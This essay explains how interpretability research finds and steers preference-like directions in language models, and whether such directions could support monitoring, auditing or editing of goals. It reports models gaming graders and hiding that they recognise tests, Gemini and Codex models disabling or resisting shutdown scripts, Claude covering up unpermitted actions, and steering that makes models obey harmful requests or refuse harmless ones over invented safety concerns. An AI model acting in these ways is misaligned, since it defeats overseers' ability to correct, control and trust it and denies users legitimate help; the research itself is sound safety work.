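# Locating a Preference Inside an AI Model: What It Can Do for Monitoring and Editing the Model's Goals

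## How a language model works inside, and why its behaviour does not settle its goals

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability measure and alter the numbers inside a neural network to learn how it computes its output. Much of the work concerns language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have found internal states that track a topic or a model's readiness to refuse a request and, more recently, states that track which tasks a model chooses. Here, a "value-like preference" means a stable tendency to choose some tasks or outcomes over others, whether or not the model feels or wants anything. Such preferences matter for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, because they may determine what a model does in situations nobody tested.

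### From text to the next token

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the model as refining its representation of each token layer by layer.

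That representation is a vector, or list of numbers, at each token position. The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as the embedding, a learned vector for the token itself, and each layer then reads it and adds another vector to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the vector the residual stream and treated it as a channel through which the layers pass information to one another.

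Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head assigns a share of attention to that position and each earlier one, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream. In "Ravi lost the form, so she printed him another", a head at "him" can bring in information from "Ravi". The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list, typically four times as long, whose entries are called neurons. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and converts the result back to the original size before adding it to the residual stream.

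Since the parts only ever add, the vector that comes out at the top is a plain sum:

final vector = embedding + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLP layers added

This description leaves out a rescaling step, which complicates the arithmetic but doesn't change the picture much. The model converts the final vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can analyse transformers largely because each vector is a sum of contributions from the model's parts. They can work out what one head contributed, and what a layer adds stays available to later layers unless another part removes it. So it makes sense to look for a concept at a particular site, such as a layer, token position, head or neuron.

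A language model's weights are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one text to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights while processing a particular text, so they change when a word in the prompt changes.

### Concepts as directions

Researchers disagree about whether individual neurons are a good place to look for concepts. For several years most of the field thought they were not, because many neurons respond to several things that look unrelated. But Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that in one open model roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By contrast, nothing in a transformer's design singles out the individual numbers in the residual stream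 vector, so there is no particular reason for the 500th entry to stand for anything.

Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed vectors in the space of possible activations. The hypothesis is that an activation extends far along a direction when some concept is strongly present, and barely at all when it is absent. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weaker one, in which they work for some. The evidence supports the weaker version. Probes and steering succeed for many concepts, but researchers have also found concepts that lie along curved surfaces or are spread over several interacting parts of the space.

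A linear probe is a way of reading a direction. It takes an activation x, multiplies each entry by a number, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

The researcher fits w and b to examples with known answers, for instance activations from many tasks together with a measure of how much the model prefers each one. Steering is a way of writing along a direction. While the model runs, extra code replaces the activation x with

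x + c·v

where v is the direction and c sets the strength.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per position, and a researcher had fitted a probe for task preference with w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −1. A task about geometry produces the activation (3, 1), which scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 − 1 = 2.0. A task about filing produces (−1, 2), which scores −0.8 + 1.2 − 1 = −0.6. The probe therefore predicts that the model will choose geometry. If the researcher then steers the filing task along the probe's direction, with v = (0.8, 0.6) and c = 3, its activation becomes (1.4, 3.8) and its score becomes 1.12 + 2.28 − 1 = 2.4, higher than geometry's. The model would switch to filing if its later layers use this direction to produce the choice. Otherwise, the steering would raise the probe's score without changing the choice.

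A probe can miss a change in the activation. Suppose we steer the filing task with c = 3 again, but along v = (−0.6, 0.8), which is at right angles to w. The activation moves just as far as before, to (−2.8, 4.4), but the score is still −0.6.

The same procedure works in a full-size model, with thousands of numbers instead of two. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report on Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, the model chose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 10,000, and its choices were used to give each task a preference score. A probe on the residual stream at layer 31 of 62 then predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. Steering had a weaker effect. Adding the probe's direction at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's shifted the model's choices by about 17% on pairs where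 its choices already varied without steering.

Directions can also be found without a probe. A common method is to average the activations from each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* used 270 pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, the model was told that a script would verify the answer, and in the other that a human would evaluate it. Adding the resulting direction at a single layer of the open model Qwen3.6-27B made the model more likely to take violent actions in simulated scenarios, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The experimenters were unsure how to interpret this, but it shows at least that a direction can have effects beyond what the prompts used to build it would suggest.

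### Changing one run and changing the model

Steering does not change the model's weights, so it affects only the copy it is applied to, and only while the extra code is running. A change to the weights applies to every later text and passes to every copy of the altered model. Developers change the weights broadly when they fine-tune a model, or train it further on new examples. Researchers also attempt weight edits, which alter a few chosen parameters in the hope of changing one behaviour and little else.

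Steering and weight editing can amount to the same computation. An MLP layer often ends by adding a constant vector, stored in the weights, to its output. Adding c·v to that constant steers the model at every position of every text, with no extra code. Most weight edits instead change the numbers that multiply the activation, so the size and direction of their effect depend on the text. Steering is easier to control, because an operator can switch it on for one conversation, vary its strength, or drop it if the output turns to nonsense. A weight edit stays in effect without further intervention, but so do its side effects, until someone finds them and restores the old weights.

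### Two models that pass the same tests

Different goals can produce the same behaviour on every test, so developers can't rely on tests alone to identify a model's goals. This is the main reason the model's internal workings matter for alignment.

After learning to predict text, a modern assistant usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers, a grader (a person, another model or a set of automatic checks) scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose this process produces two models, a helper that picks whichever answer serves the user best and a rating-seeker that picks whichever answer it expects the grader to score highest.

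A user asks both for a function that counts the days between two dates, and supplies some tests for it. In the first case all the tests are right. In the second, one test is wrong: it expects 365 days from 1 January 2024 to 1 January 2025, although 2024 was a leap year and the answer is 366. The grader checks only whether the tests pass. With invented scores out of ten, the options look like this:

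| Case | Possible answer | Use to the user | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests right | A correct function | 9 | 9 |
| All tests right | A function with a bug | 2 | 1 |
| One test wrong | A correct function, with a note about the faulty test | 9 | 3 |
| One test wrong | A function with a special case that returns 365 | 2 | 9 |

When the tests are right, both models write the correct function, and their code may be identical. When a test is wrong, the helper reports the fault and fails the test, while the rating-seeker adds the special case. Ten thousand more tasks with correct tests would not help us tell the models apart, because both goals favour the same answer on each one. Only tasks where the two goals favour different answers can help distinguish them.

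Further training alone does not solve this problem. Both models earn full marks when the grader scores correctly, so training favours neither. It rewards the rating-seeker when the grader makes a mistake.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin at the end of a level. Everything the agent does in training fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". The two goals require different behaviour once someone moves the coin, and agents trained this way have run to the end and left the coin behind.

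*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence of something like the rating-seeker in a large language model. The researchers used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures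 were 40% and 24%. More training of this kind had apparently made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

This behavioural experiment did separate the two goals, so behaviour can sometimes reveal which one a model has. But the researchers had to suspect a particular rival goal beforehand and build a situation in which it conflicted with the intended one. They also had to plant the conflict through fine-tuning, partly because a capable model may recognise a grader's preference in its prompt as a test. In one transcript they selected, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so it made the same choice as the helper but did so to get a good rating. The result also covers only the kinds of task they tried.

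Recent models can easily tell many of Anthropic's evaluations from at least some kinds of real use, according to the company's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report that accompanies the model. In one test, a prescription at ten times the normal dose was about to go out automatically, and the model called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" in its reasoning before working out what the evaluators wanted. Anthropic was still fairly confident that it could catch major problems, partly because its earlier models had behaved in use much as the tests predicted. That track record is weaker evidence about a model like the rating-seeker, which would build up the same record for as long as good ratings and good conduct coincided.

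There are more than two candidates. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on what training selects for, adds a model that follows a patchwork of habits that happened to score well, and one that does what training rewards in order to gain influence later. All of these models could behave alike in training. In an unfamiliar situation, the model with the patchwork of habits might just become clumsy, whereas the one seeking influence might try to disable its overseers.

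The helper and the rating-seeker give different answers to the faulty date test, so their computations must differ somewhere, and looking inside the models might show where. A probe for "expected rating" might not find the difference, because the helper may also predict its ratings well, and the rating-seeker needs a good estimate of what users find useful. Both quantities could be readable in both models, but a different one drives the choice in each. Methods such as activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another and measures how the output changes, are meant to identify which quantity drives the choice.

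## The argument that a located preference could be watched or changed

Suppose a researcher finds a direction inside the rating-seeker that stands for "expected rating". A developer might watch that direction while the model works, look for it in an audit before release, or alter it so that the model stops chasing ratings. The hope that such a find could help with alignment rests on six premises:

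1. Some internal state plays the part of a preference. It ranks the options, and the model's choices follow it.
2. That state sits in a small enough part of the model for existing methods to find it.
3. The part they find does in ordinary operation what it did in the experiment.
4. Its reading keeps its meaning in the situations that matter.
5. Changing it changes the preference, lastingly, and changes little else.
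6. The rest of the model will serve whatever goal a developer puts in its place.

A model whose choices come from many separate habits might pick geometry over filing for dozens of unrelated reasons. It would then have no preference to locate, and premise 1 would be false. Even a real preference could be spread across thousands of parts of the model, or take a form that a search for directions misses, and then premise 2 would be false.

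The argument needs Premise 3 because an experiment shows only what a part can do under the experimenter's conditions. For example, steering with a large c can push an activation further than any ordinary text would, and the model's choice may then change by a route the model never otherwise uses.

Premise 4 concerns a gap in the data. Researchers fit probes on choices that are easy to collect, such as whether the model would rather do geometry or filing. But a developer wants to know what the model prefers when it could switch off a monitoring script unnoticed. Nobody has thousands of labelled examples of that, so the developer has to trust that a high probe score means the same thing in that situation as it does for geometry.

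Premise 5 contains several claims. An edit might change what the model reports about its preferences without changing its choices, or it might wear off in the next round of fine-tuning. It might also remove the model's ability to sort documents along with its dislike of filing. Edits to a model's knowledge can have similar problems. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined open models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity facts, and most of the methods appeared to hide the facts rather than remove them.

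Premise 6 is about the rest of the model, outside the located part. Replacing "get a high rating" with "serve the user" helps only if the model then uses its planning and knowledge for the new goal as it did for the old one.

Watching a preference and changing it need different premises, because a probe can give a reliable reading from a part of the model that has no influence on the choice. For example, an early layer might compute how much the model favours a task, then pass the result both to the layers that produce the choice and to a direction that no later part of the model uses. A probe on that direction would predict the choice perfectly, but changing the direction would not affect the choice.

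### Which use needs which premises

A car's fuel gauge has the same limitation. The needle follows the fuel level because a float in the tank moves it, and a driver can rely on it for years without knowing that. It may mislead on a steep hill, where the fuel runs to one end of the tank. If the needle drops overnight, the driver has a reason to check for a leak. But pushing the needle to "full" adds no petrol. The driver has to find the tank to add fuel, and a petrol engine won't run if the tank is drained and refilled with diesel.

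| Use | What the located part has to be | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding leads in an audit | A hint that is right often enough to be worth checking | 2 |
| Monitoring a model at work | A correlate of the preference, or of the behaviour it leads to | 2 and 4 |
| Editing a preference | A cause of the model's choices | 1 to 5 |
| Replacing a goal outright | A cause that the rest of the model will serve in its new form | 1 to 6 |

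An audit needs the least accuracy, because a wrong lead wastes only the time spent checking it. If one lead in five is real and each takes a day to check, an auditor spends about five days per real problem, which is reasonable before a major release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of this kind at Anthropic. The researchers trained one language model to turn activations into written descriptions and a second to rebuild the activations from the text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers then corroborated those cases with independent methods, so they didn't need every description to be right.

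Establishing that a model has no harmful goal is much harder than finding leads to investigate. An auditor who reports no harmful goal assumes that the search would have found one if it existed, which requires a far stronger version of premise 2.

Auditors also sometimes change a model to test it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The change could be temporary, but it had to leave most other things in the model alone, as premise 5 requires. If the direction also represented some concept related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the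 misconduct it seemed to uncover. The Google DeepMind team doubted that this had happened but thought it important to rule out.

A monitor can rely on an internal signal that correlates with a behaviour, whether or not the signal helps cause it, as long as the correlation holds. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that "accompanies" reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The company built probes that detect the signal. They would become unreliable if the correlation broke, which could happen on an unfamiliar kind of task or after further training that happens to penalise high probe readings.

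Editing something that only correlates with a preference can leave a developer worse off than making no edit. The edit lowers the reading on a monitor that used to detect the preference, but leaves the preference in place, so the monitor no longer detects it.

Weak interpretability tools help least with replacing a goal. The essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes that developers point an AI's internal search process at a target of their choosing. A commenter objected that crude information about which neurons are active is useless for replacing a goal, though in some other schemes it could help one AI expose another's plans.

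### What the laboratories want

Some people initially hoped for broad control over models. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggested that researchers could find the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesign them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that looking inside a model might let developers block all jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. Both ideas depend on a fairly complete understanding of the model. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since turned to work that can be useful without one.

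Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main aim. Progress had been disappointing, and most existing techniques struggled with long chains of reasoning and with models acting as agents. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many parts that each ideally stand for one concept. For much of that time it judged them by how accurately they reproduced the activations, but it later found this measure hard to connect to any use. It had also expected classifiers built on these parts to perform better on unfamiliar data, and they generally did not. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, a direction built from a single pair of contrasting prompts gave the best results.

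The team now picks tasks with a measurable result, such as extracting a goal that other researchers have trained into a model, and tries the simplest methods first. It also wants researchers to check their findings against behaviour. It gives more weight to a direction that makes blackmail more frequent when someone steers the model with it than to a part whose activity only looks like evaluation awareness. That is a sensible standard for anyone who hopes to edit a preference, but meeting it shows only that the direction can change behaviour, which does not settle premise 3.

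Anthropic's team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One priority is monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's reasoning is missing from its text, monitoring that reasoning requires examining the model's activations.

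The other priority is to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Like someone editing the model, they need to find a cause, but only for one episode that has already happened. They can rerun the episode with the suspected part of the model altered, without assuming that the part means the same thing in every context or that it can be changed permanently.

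### Whether looking inside is worth the effort

Sceptics doubt that even these uses justify the resources they take. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that almost anything people want from interpretability is probably easier to get without it, especially when the aim is to counter deceptive models. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and say that years of work have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. That claim is hard to defend in full after the audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the objection about resources is stronger.

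In work by Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like a preference for staying switched on. The team could have searched the activations for one, with some effort. Instead it read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that Gemini was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The same clarification didn't fully work on some of OpenAI's Codex models, which the research group Palisade found still occasionally resisted. But for Gemini, the team could diagnose and fix the behaviour by reading its reasoning and rewording the prompt, without locating a preference in the activations.

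Better training is another alternative to locating the preference. A developer who corrects the faulty date test removes one reward for the special case without needing to understand the model's internals. But somebody has to know which tests are faulty, and sufficiently realistic data is very hard to make, which is partly why the Google DeepMind team chose evaluation awareness as an example.

The usual defence of interpretability is that a deceptive model can tell its overseers what they want to hear, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, rejects this as a reason to expect high reliability. Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who once held the view himself, thinks it holds interpretability to a more lenient standard than behavioural tests. Interpretability tools make errors even when the model isn't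 hiding anything, and no one knows how much of a model researchers would have to understand to rule out deception. When a commenter proposed running only the 99.9% of a model that researchers understood, another replied that explanations so far covered perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they addressed.

A partial view can therefore create false confidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful goal, and uses a tool that detects such goals half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. That result is useful, but a developer who takes it as proof that the model is safe and drops other safeguards may end up with more risk than before.

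Nanda still wants interpretability as one defence among several, because its failures may differ from those of other methods. If a monitor reading the model's written reasoning missed 10% of serious incidents and a probe missed 30%, only 3% would get past both, provided the two failed independently. If the probe missed everything the other monitor missed, it would catch no additional incidents. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

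In May 2025 Nanda rated monitoring a model's written reasoning as an easier gain than interpretability. Lindsey's reports from late 2026 weaken that comparison, because such monitoring is becoming somewhat less effective on the newest models. A commenter on Nanda's essay had raised a related concern. Companies work hard to make their assistants sound friendly, the commenter argued, so a real product's statements about its goals may be less trustworthy than a research model's. But these points don't show that internal readings are accurate. Some researchers prefer safeguards that depend on neither method, such as limits on what an AI can do.

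Another reply to sceptics is that interpretability has already produced improvements. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several, including better image classifiers and new model architectures. Most of these are performance gains, which are weak evidence that anyone can read or change a model's goals.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of fully understanding models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares using fixes that nobody understands to toggling settings in broken software until it happens to work. A developer who knows why a fix works has some warning of when it will stop working. Premises 3 and 4 require that kind of warning, and a good score on today's tests can't provide it. One commenter replied that models are too detailed for anyone to rule out hidden structure that would overturn an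 explanation, and that models often compensate when researchers disable a part, which muddles the results of experiments. Gao accepts that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise.

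## What would count as a preference inside a model

Under premise 1, some internal state ranks the model's options, and the model chooses according to that ranking. A direction that a researcher has labelled "value" may be such a state, or it may be another state that tends to be more active for the options the model picks. It might encode the model's knowledge of what people call good, a descriptive feature such as "this is a maths problem" that usually accompanies preferred tasks, or an estimate of whether the model's current plan will succeed. Only a valuation, meaning a state that represents how favourable an option is to the model and helps to drive its choice, would satisfy the premise.

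### One choice and four readings

Take a model that normally picks maths over almost anything else. A user asks it to play a novelist who finds equations tedious, then offers it a choice of four tasks. With invented scores out of ten, perfect probes for the four quantities might give these readings:

| Task | People call it good | It is maths | The model would succeed | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
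| Write an appeal for a food bank | 9 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Solve an olympiad problem | 5 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Put six names in alphabetical order | 4 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Write a ghost story | 5 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

The model writes the ghost story, which ranks first only in the valuation column. It can represent that people admire work for a food bank and still have no tendency to choose that work. It predicts that it will get the alphabetical list right, but that doesn't make it pick the list. The maths reading is the most likely to mislead a researcher. Before the user brought in the novelist, a probe for "is this maths?" would have predicted the model's choices well, so anyone who fitted a probe to those choices could have found the maths feature and labelled it "preference". Now that the novelist has been introduced, that feature picks out the task the model is least likely to choose.

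The example suggests two tests. In the first, researchers change what the model prefers while keeping the tasks the same, and check whether the reading changes too. In the second, they change the internal state and check whether the model's choice changes accordingly. A feature that only describes the task should fail the first test. But knowledge of what this particular novelist would enjoy could pass it, since a model may represent a character's tastes without acting on them, so the second test is more informative.

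Philosophers draw a similar line between belief and desire. In the usual account, which PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* summarises, a belief functions to represent the world accurately, and a desire functions to make the world fit it. Readings of public approval, subject matter and likely success can be accurate or mistaken, as beliefs can. A valuation functions to bring about a choice, which makes it more like a desire. David Chalmers has urged researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes towards propositions, such as belief and desire, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. A probe that detects "a ghost story gets written" would identify the proposition but not the attitude, because the model could be predicting the story or aiming at it.

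*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a report on research supervised by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, notes that many philosophers take a desire to be an evaluative representation that drives behaviour, though some add further conditions. An evaluative representation, in the report's sense, must encode some quantifiable value for the system and play a causal role in how the system selects actions. Neither condition requires feeling. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, arguably met both, since it scored board positions and favoured moves that led to high scores. This is a low bar for a desire, but a developer who wants to edit a model's goals needs only a state that drives its choices.

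### How choices become utilities

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026, revised October 2026) is the fullest search so far for a state that meets both conditions. It continues the earlier work on Gemma and covers 6,000 tasks and two open models, Gemma-3-27B and the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B. The tasks include real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths, harmful requests, and prompts that set one value against another.

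In each trial the model sees two tasks and has to choose one and complete it. Researchers call the results revealed preferences, as opposed to preferences that a model merely states. They then use a Thurstonian model, a method from psychology, to give each task a score, or utility:

P(the model picks A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ is a task's utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 0.5 gives 69%, 1 gives 84% and 1.5 gives 93%.

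Suppose the model picks a geometry problem over a filing task in 84 trials out of 100, and the filing task over writing an insult in 69 out of 100. Only the gaps between utilities matter, so we can set filing at 0. Geometry then gets a utility of 1 and the insult gets −0.5. That gap of 1.5 means the model should pick geometry over the insult about 93% of the time. If it did so only 60% of the time, no set of utilities would fit all three results exactly, and the fitting procedure could only approximate them.

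6,000 tasks form about 18 million possible pairs, too many to try, so an algorithm concentrates on pairs whose estimated utilities are close and on tasks with few comparisons so far. In the earlier report, about 15 comparisons per task gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with those from repeat runs. The utilities still only approximated the model's choices, so even a probe that reproduced them perfectly would have predicted the choice in only about 87% of pairs.

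Consistent choices do not by themselves establish premise 1. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that models make consistent trade-offs and that their choices are transitive, so a model that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. But it questions whether this shows that models have goals. A model that chooses by many separate habits could also produce a consistent set of utilities.

### Whether the reading follows a changed preference

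Gilg and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the residual stream, which they read for Gemma at the marker that closes the user's message. For this step the model saw one task at a time, so the probe could not compare options. This addresses a commenter's suggestion, made about the earlier report, that such a probe might only detect which option the answer was about to mention. On new tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

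A probe could still reach a high correlation by reading features that only describe the task. The earlier report tested this by fitting the probe on 11 of 12 topics and applying it to the twelfth, and the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.82. A probe on a small text-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector but makes no choices, reached 0.35. A reader objected that this model was too small for a fair comparison, and a much larger embedding model did almost as well as Gemma before its assistant training, which had reached 0.63. So the content of a task explains a good deal of what the model picks. In the later study, the probe beat the larger embedding model on both models tested, and by a wider margin on topics left out of the fitting.

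To separate valuation from content more directly, the researchers changed the model's preferences and kept the tasks the same. In the earlier report, prompts such as "You hate cheese" changed both the model's choices and the probe's scores for tasks about the subject, and the two changes correlated at 0.95. In a harder version, the researchers gave the model a maths problem about cheese, with a prompt that it hated cheese but no instruction on how to weigh that against its usual liking for maths. The changes in scores and choices still correlated at 0.86.

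Another test used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which gave the character either a fascination with a subject or a distaste for it. Of 50 tasks, the one about that subject should show the biggest difference in probe score between the two versions, and it did in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

The researchers tested the probe with a persona called Damien Kross, a sadist who is disgusted by constructive work. They placed about 500 harmful prompts and 500 harmless counterparts in the assistant's turn and compared the probe's scores. The harmful texts scored 4.52 standard deviations below the harmless ones for the default Assistant, but 1.15 standard deviations above them for the evil persona. The text encoder's scores did not flip, even though its probe was fitted to the same utilities.

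This clean reversal occurred only on Gemma, and only in the assistant's turn. At the end of the user's message on Gemma, and at both positions on Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless shrank towards zero but didn't change sign. At the end of the user's message, the text encoder was better than the probe at telling the two kinds of text apart. But other reversals support the result. On Gemma, true statements scored 1.9 standard deviations above false ones by default and 1.84 below them when the model played a compulsive liar. On Qwen, scores for political claims changed sign between a Democratic and a Republican persona.

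Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that a persona prompt changes the description of the situation as well as the model's preferences. The probe could therefore be detecting the model's knowledge of what suits the character in the prompt, rather than its preferences. If the model plays the character faithfully, that knowledge would also predict its choices, so correlations between the probe and the choices can't rule out this explanation.

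### Whether the choice follows a changed reading

The researchers used the earlier report's method to steer Gemma towards one task in each pair and away from the other. As they moved from strong negative to strong positive steering at layer 23, the probability that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half that effect.

Steering along the direction could make the evil persona choose a helpful task over a harmful one, against its instructions, and could make the Assistant choose a harmful task. The direction therefore did more than make the model obey its prompt. If it had represented only compliance with the persona, positive steering should have pushed the evil persona towards harm no matter which task the steering was applied to.

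The near-total control is surprising because steering along a probe direction shifted choices by only about 17% in the first write-up. Neither write-up explains the difference, but the most likely cause is the layer. The earlier work used a probe from layer 31. The later study tried 20 layers and found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26, peaks at layer 23, and has almost no effect above layer 35. The choice of task pairs may also have mattered, since the earlier set included some where the model always took whichever task came first.

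A probe can predict utilities moderately well as early as layer 2, with a correlation of about 0.6, but at the marker that ends the user's message it does best at layer 32. A further experiment used activation patching at that marker, copying activations between prompts that gave the same two tasks in opposite orders. The copied activations reversed the choice in more than half of cases at layers 28 to 34, and in almost none from layer 35 onward.

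The researchers tentatively suggest that Gemma first computes how favourable each task is at the task's own tokens, then stores its choice at the end of the message and finishes using it by layer 35. A probe can still read the preference in later layers, but the signal there no longer affects the choice.

The stored choice is also partly about position. When the researchers replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, patching still reversed the choice about 31% of the time, compared with 84% when the tasks stayed the same. So part of what the marker carries is "take the second option", whatever that option is, and labelling this site "preference for geometry" would be partly wrong.

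Steering also affected more than choices between tasks. Strong positive steering raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Strong negative steering made it refuse harmless requests and cite made-up safety concerns. At the positive extreme, the model sometimes turned work down as beneath it. Gilg and colleagues describe this as a single evaluative stance that ranges from aversion to assertiveness. The effects fit a general valuation, but they could also reflect something broader, such as a readiness to act, that affects task choice along with other behavior.

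In one prompt, a routine request from a finance director hid a tip to a friend about an unannounced acquisition. In harmless versions of such prompts, negative steering at the corresponding passage made the model raise invented ethical problems 49% of the time, compared with 2% when the researchers steered a neutral passage of similar length. The effect depended on which passage they steered, as we would expect if the direction encodes how the model evaluates particular things.

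### One direction among several

Gemma can apparently choose without this direction. When the researchers removed it from the activations at every token, including at layer 23, the model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same in most tests. This is odd, since one random direction in a space of more than 5,000 dimensions would not normally seem important. The researchers think the computation is probably spread over enough other directions that the model doesn't need this one, but they acknowledge that removing any single direction may be too small a change to test the idea.

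They found several other directions that predict preferences. After removing the first direction, they fitted a new probe to what remained, removed its direction, and repeated the process. On the same mix of topics, each new probe did nearly as well as the one before. On a topic left out of the fitting, performance collapsed after the first removal, so the later probes seem to have relied on features of particular topics. But the second direction predicted how preferences shift between personas almost as well as the first. The paper therefore claims that a preference direction exists, but not that it is unique.

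Steering also did not carry over to the larger model, Qwen. The probe predicted utilities better on Qwen than on Gemma, but steering moved Qwen's choices by 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma, on a scale where 1 is full control. Increasing the strength fortyfold did not help. The result could reflect the method more than the model, because this was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and steering along a single direction tends to be weak in models like Qwen that route each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Still, premise 1 has support from prediction on both models but from intervention only on Gemma.

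### Directions that resemble a preference

Other researchers have found directions that fit one of the rival readings in the table better than they fit a valuation, most clearly the estimate of success. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They ran these conversations through Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the first paragraph after the player had discovered the rule, they subtracted the average activation before the rule-satisfying token from the average after it. The difference gave them a direction for being on the right track.

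The direction also worked far outside the game. On hard maths problems, activations were higher along it before the model expressed confidence in its answer, and fell just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Steering towards the high end made the model persist with its approach, and steering towards the low end made it backtrack. Among real user questions, "is Taiwan China?" scored near the bottom and requests to extract a figure from a text scored near the top.

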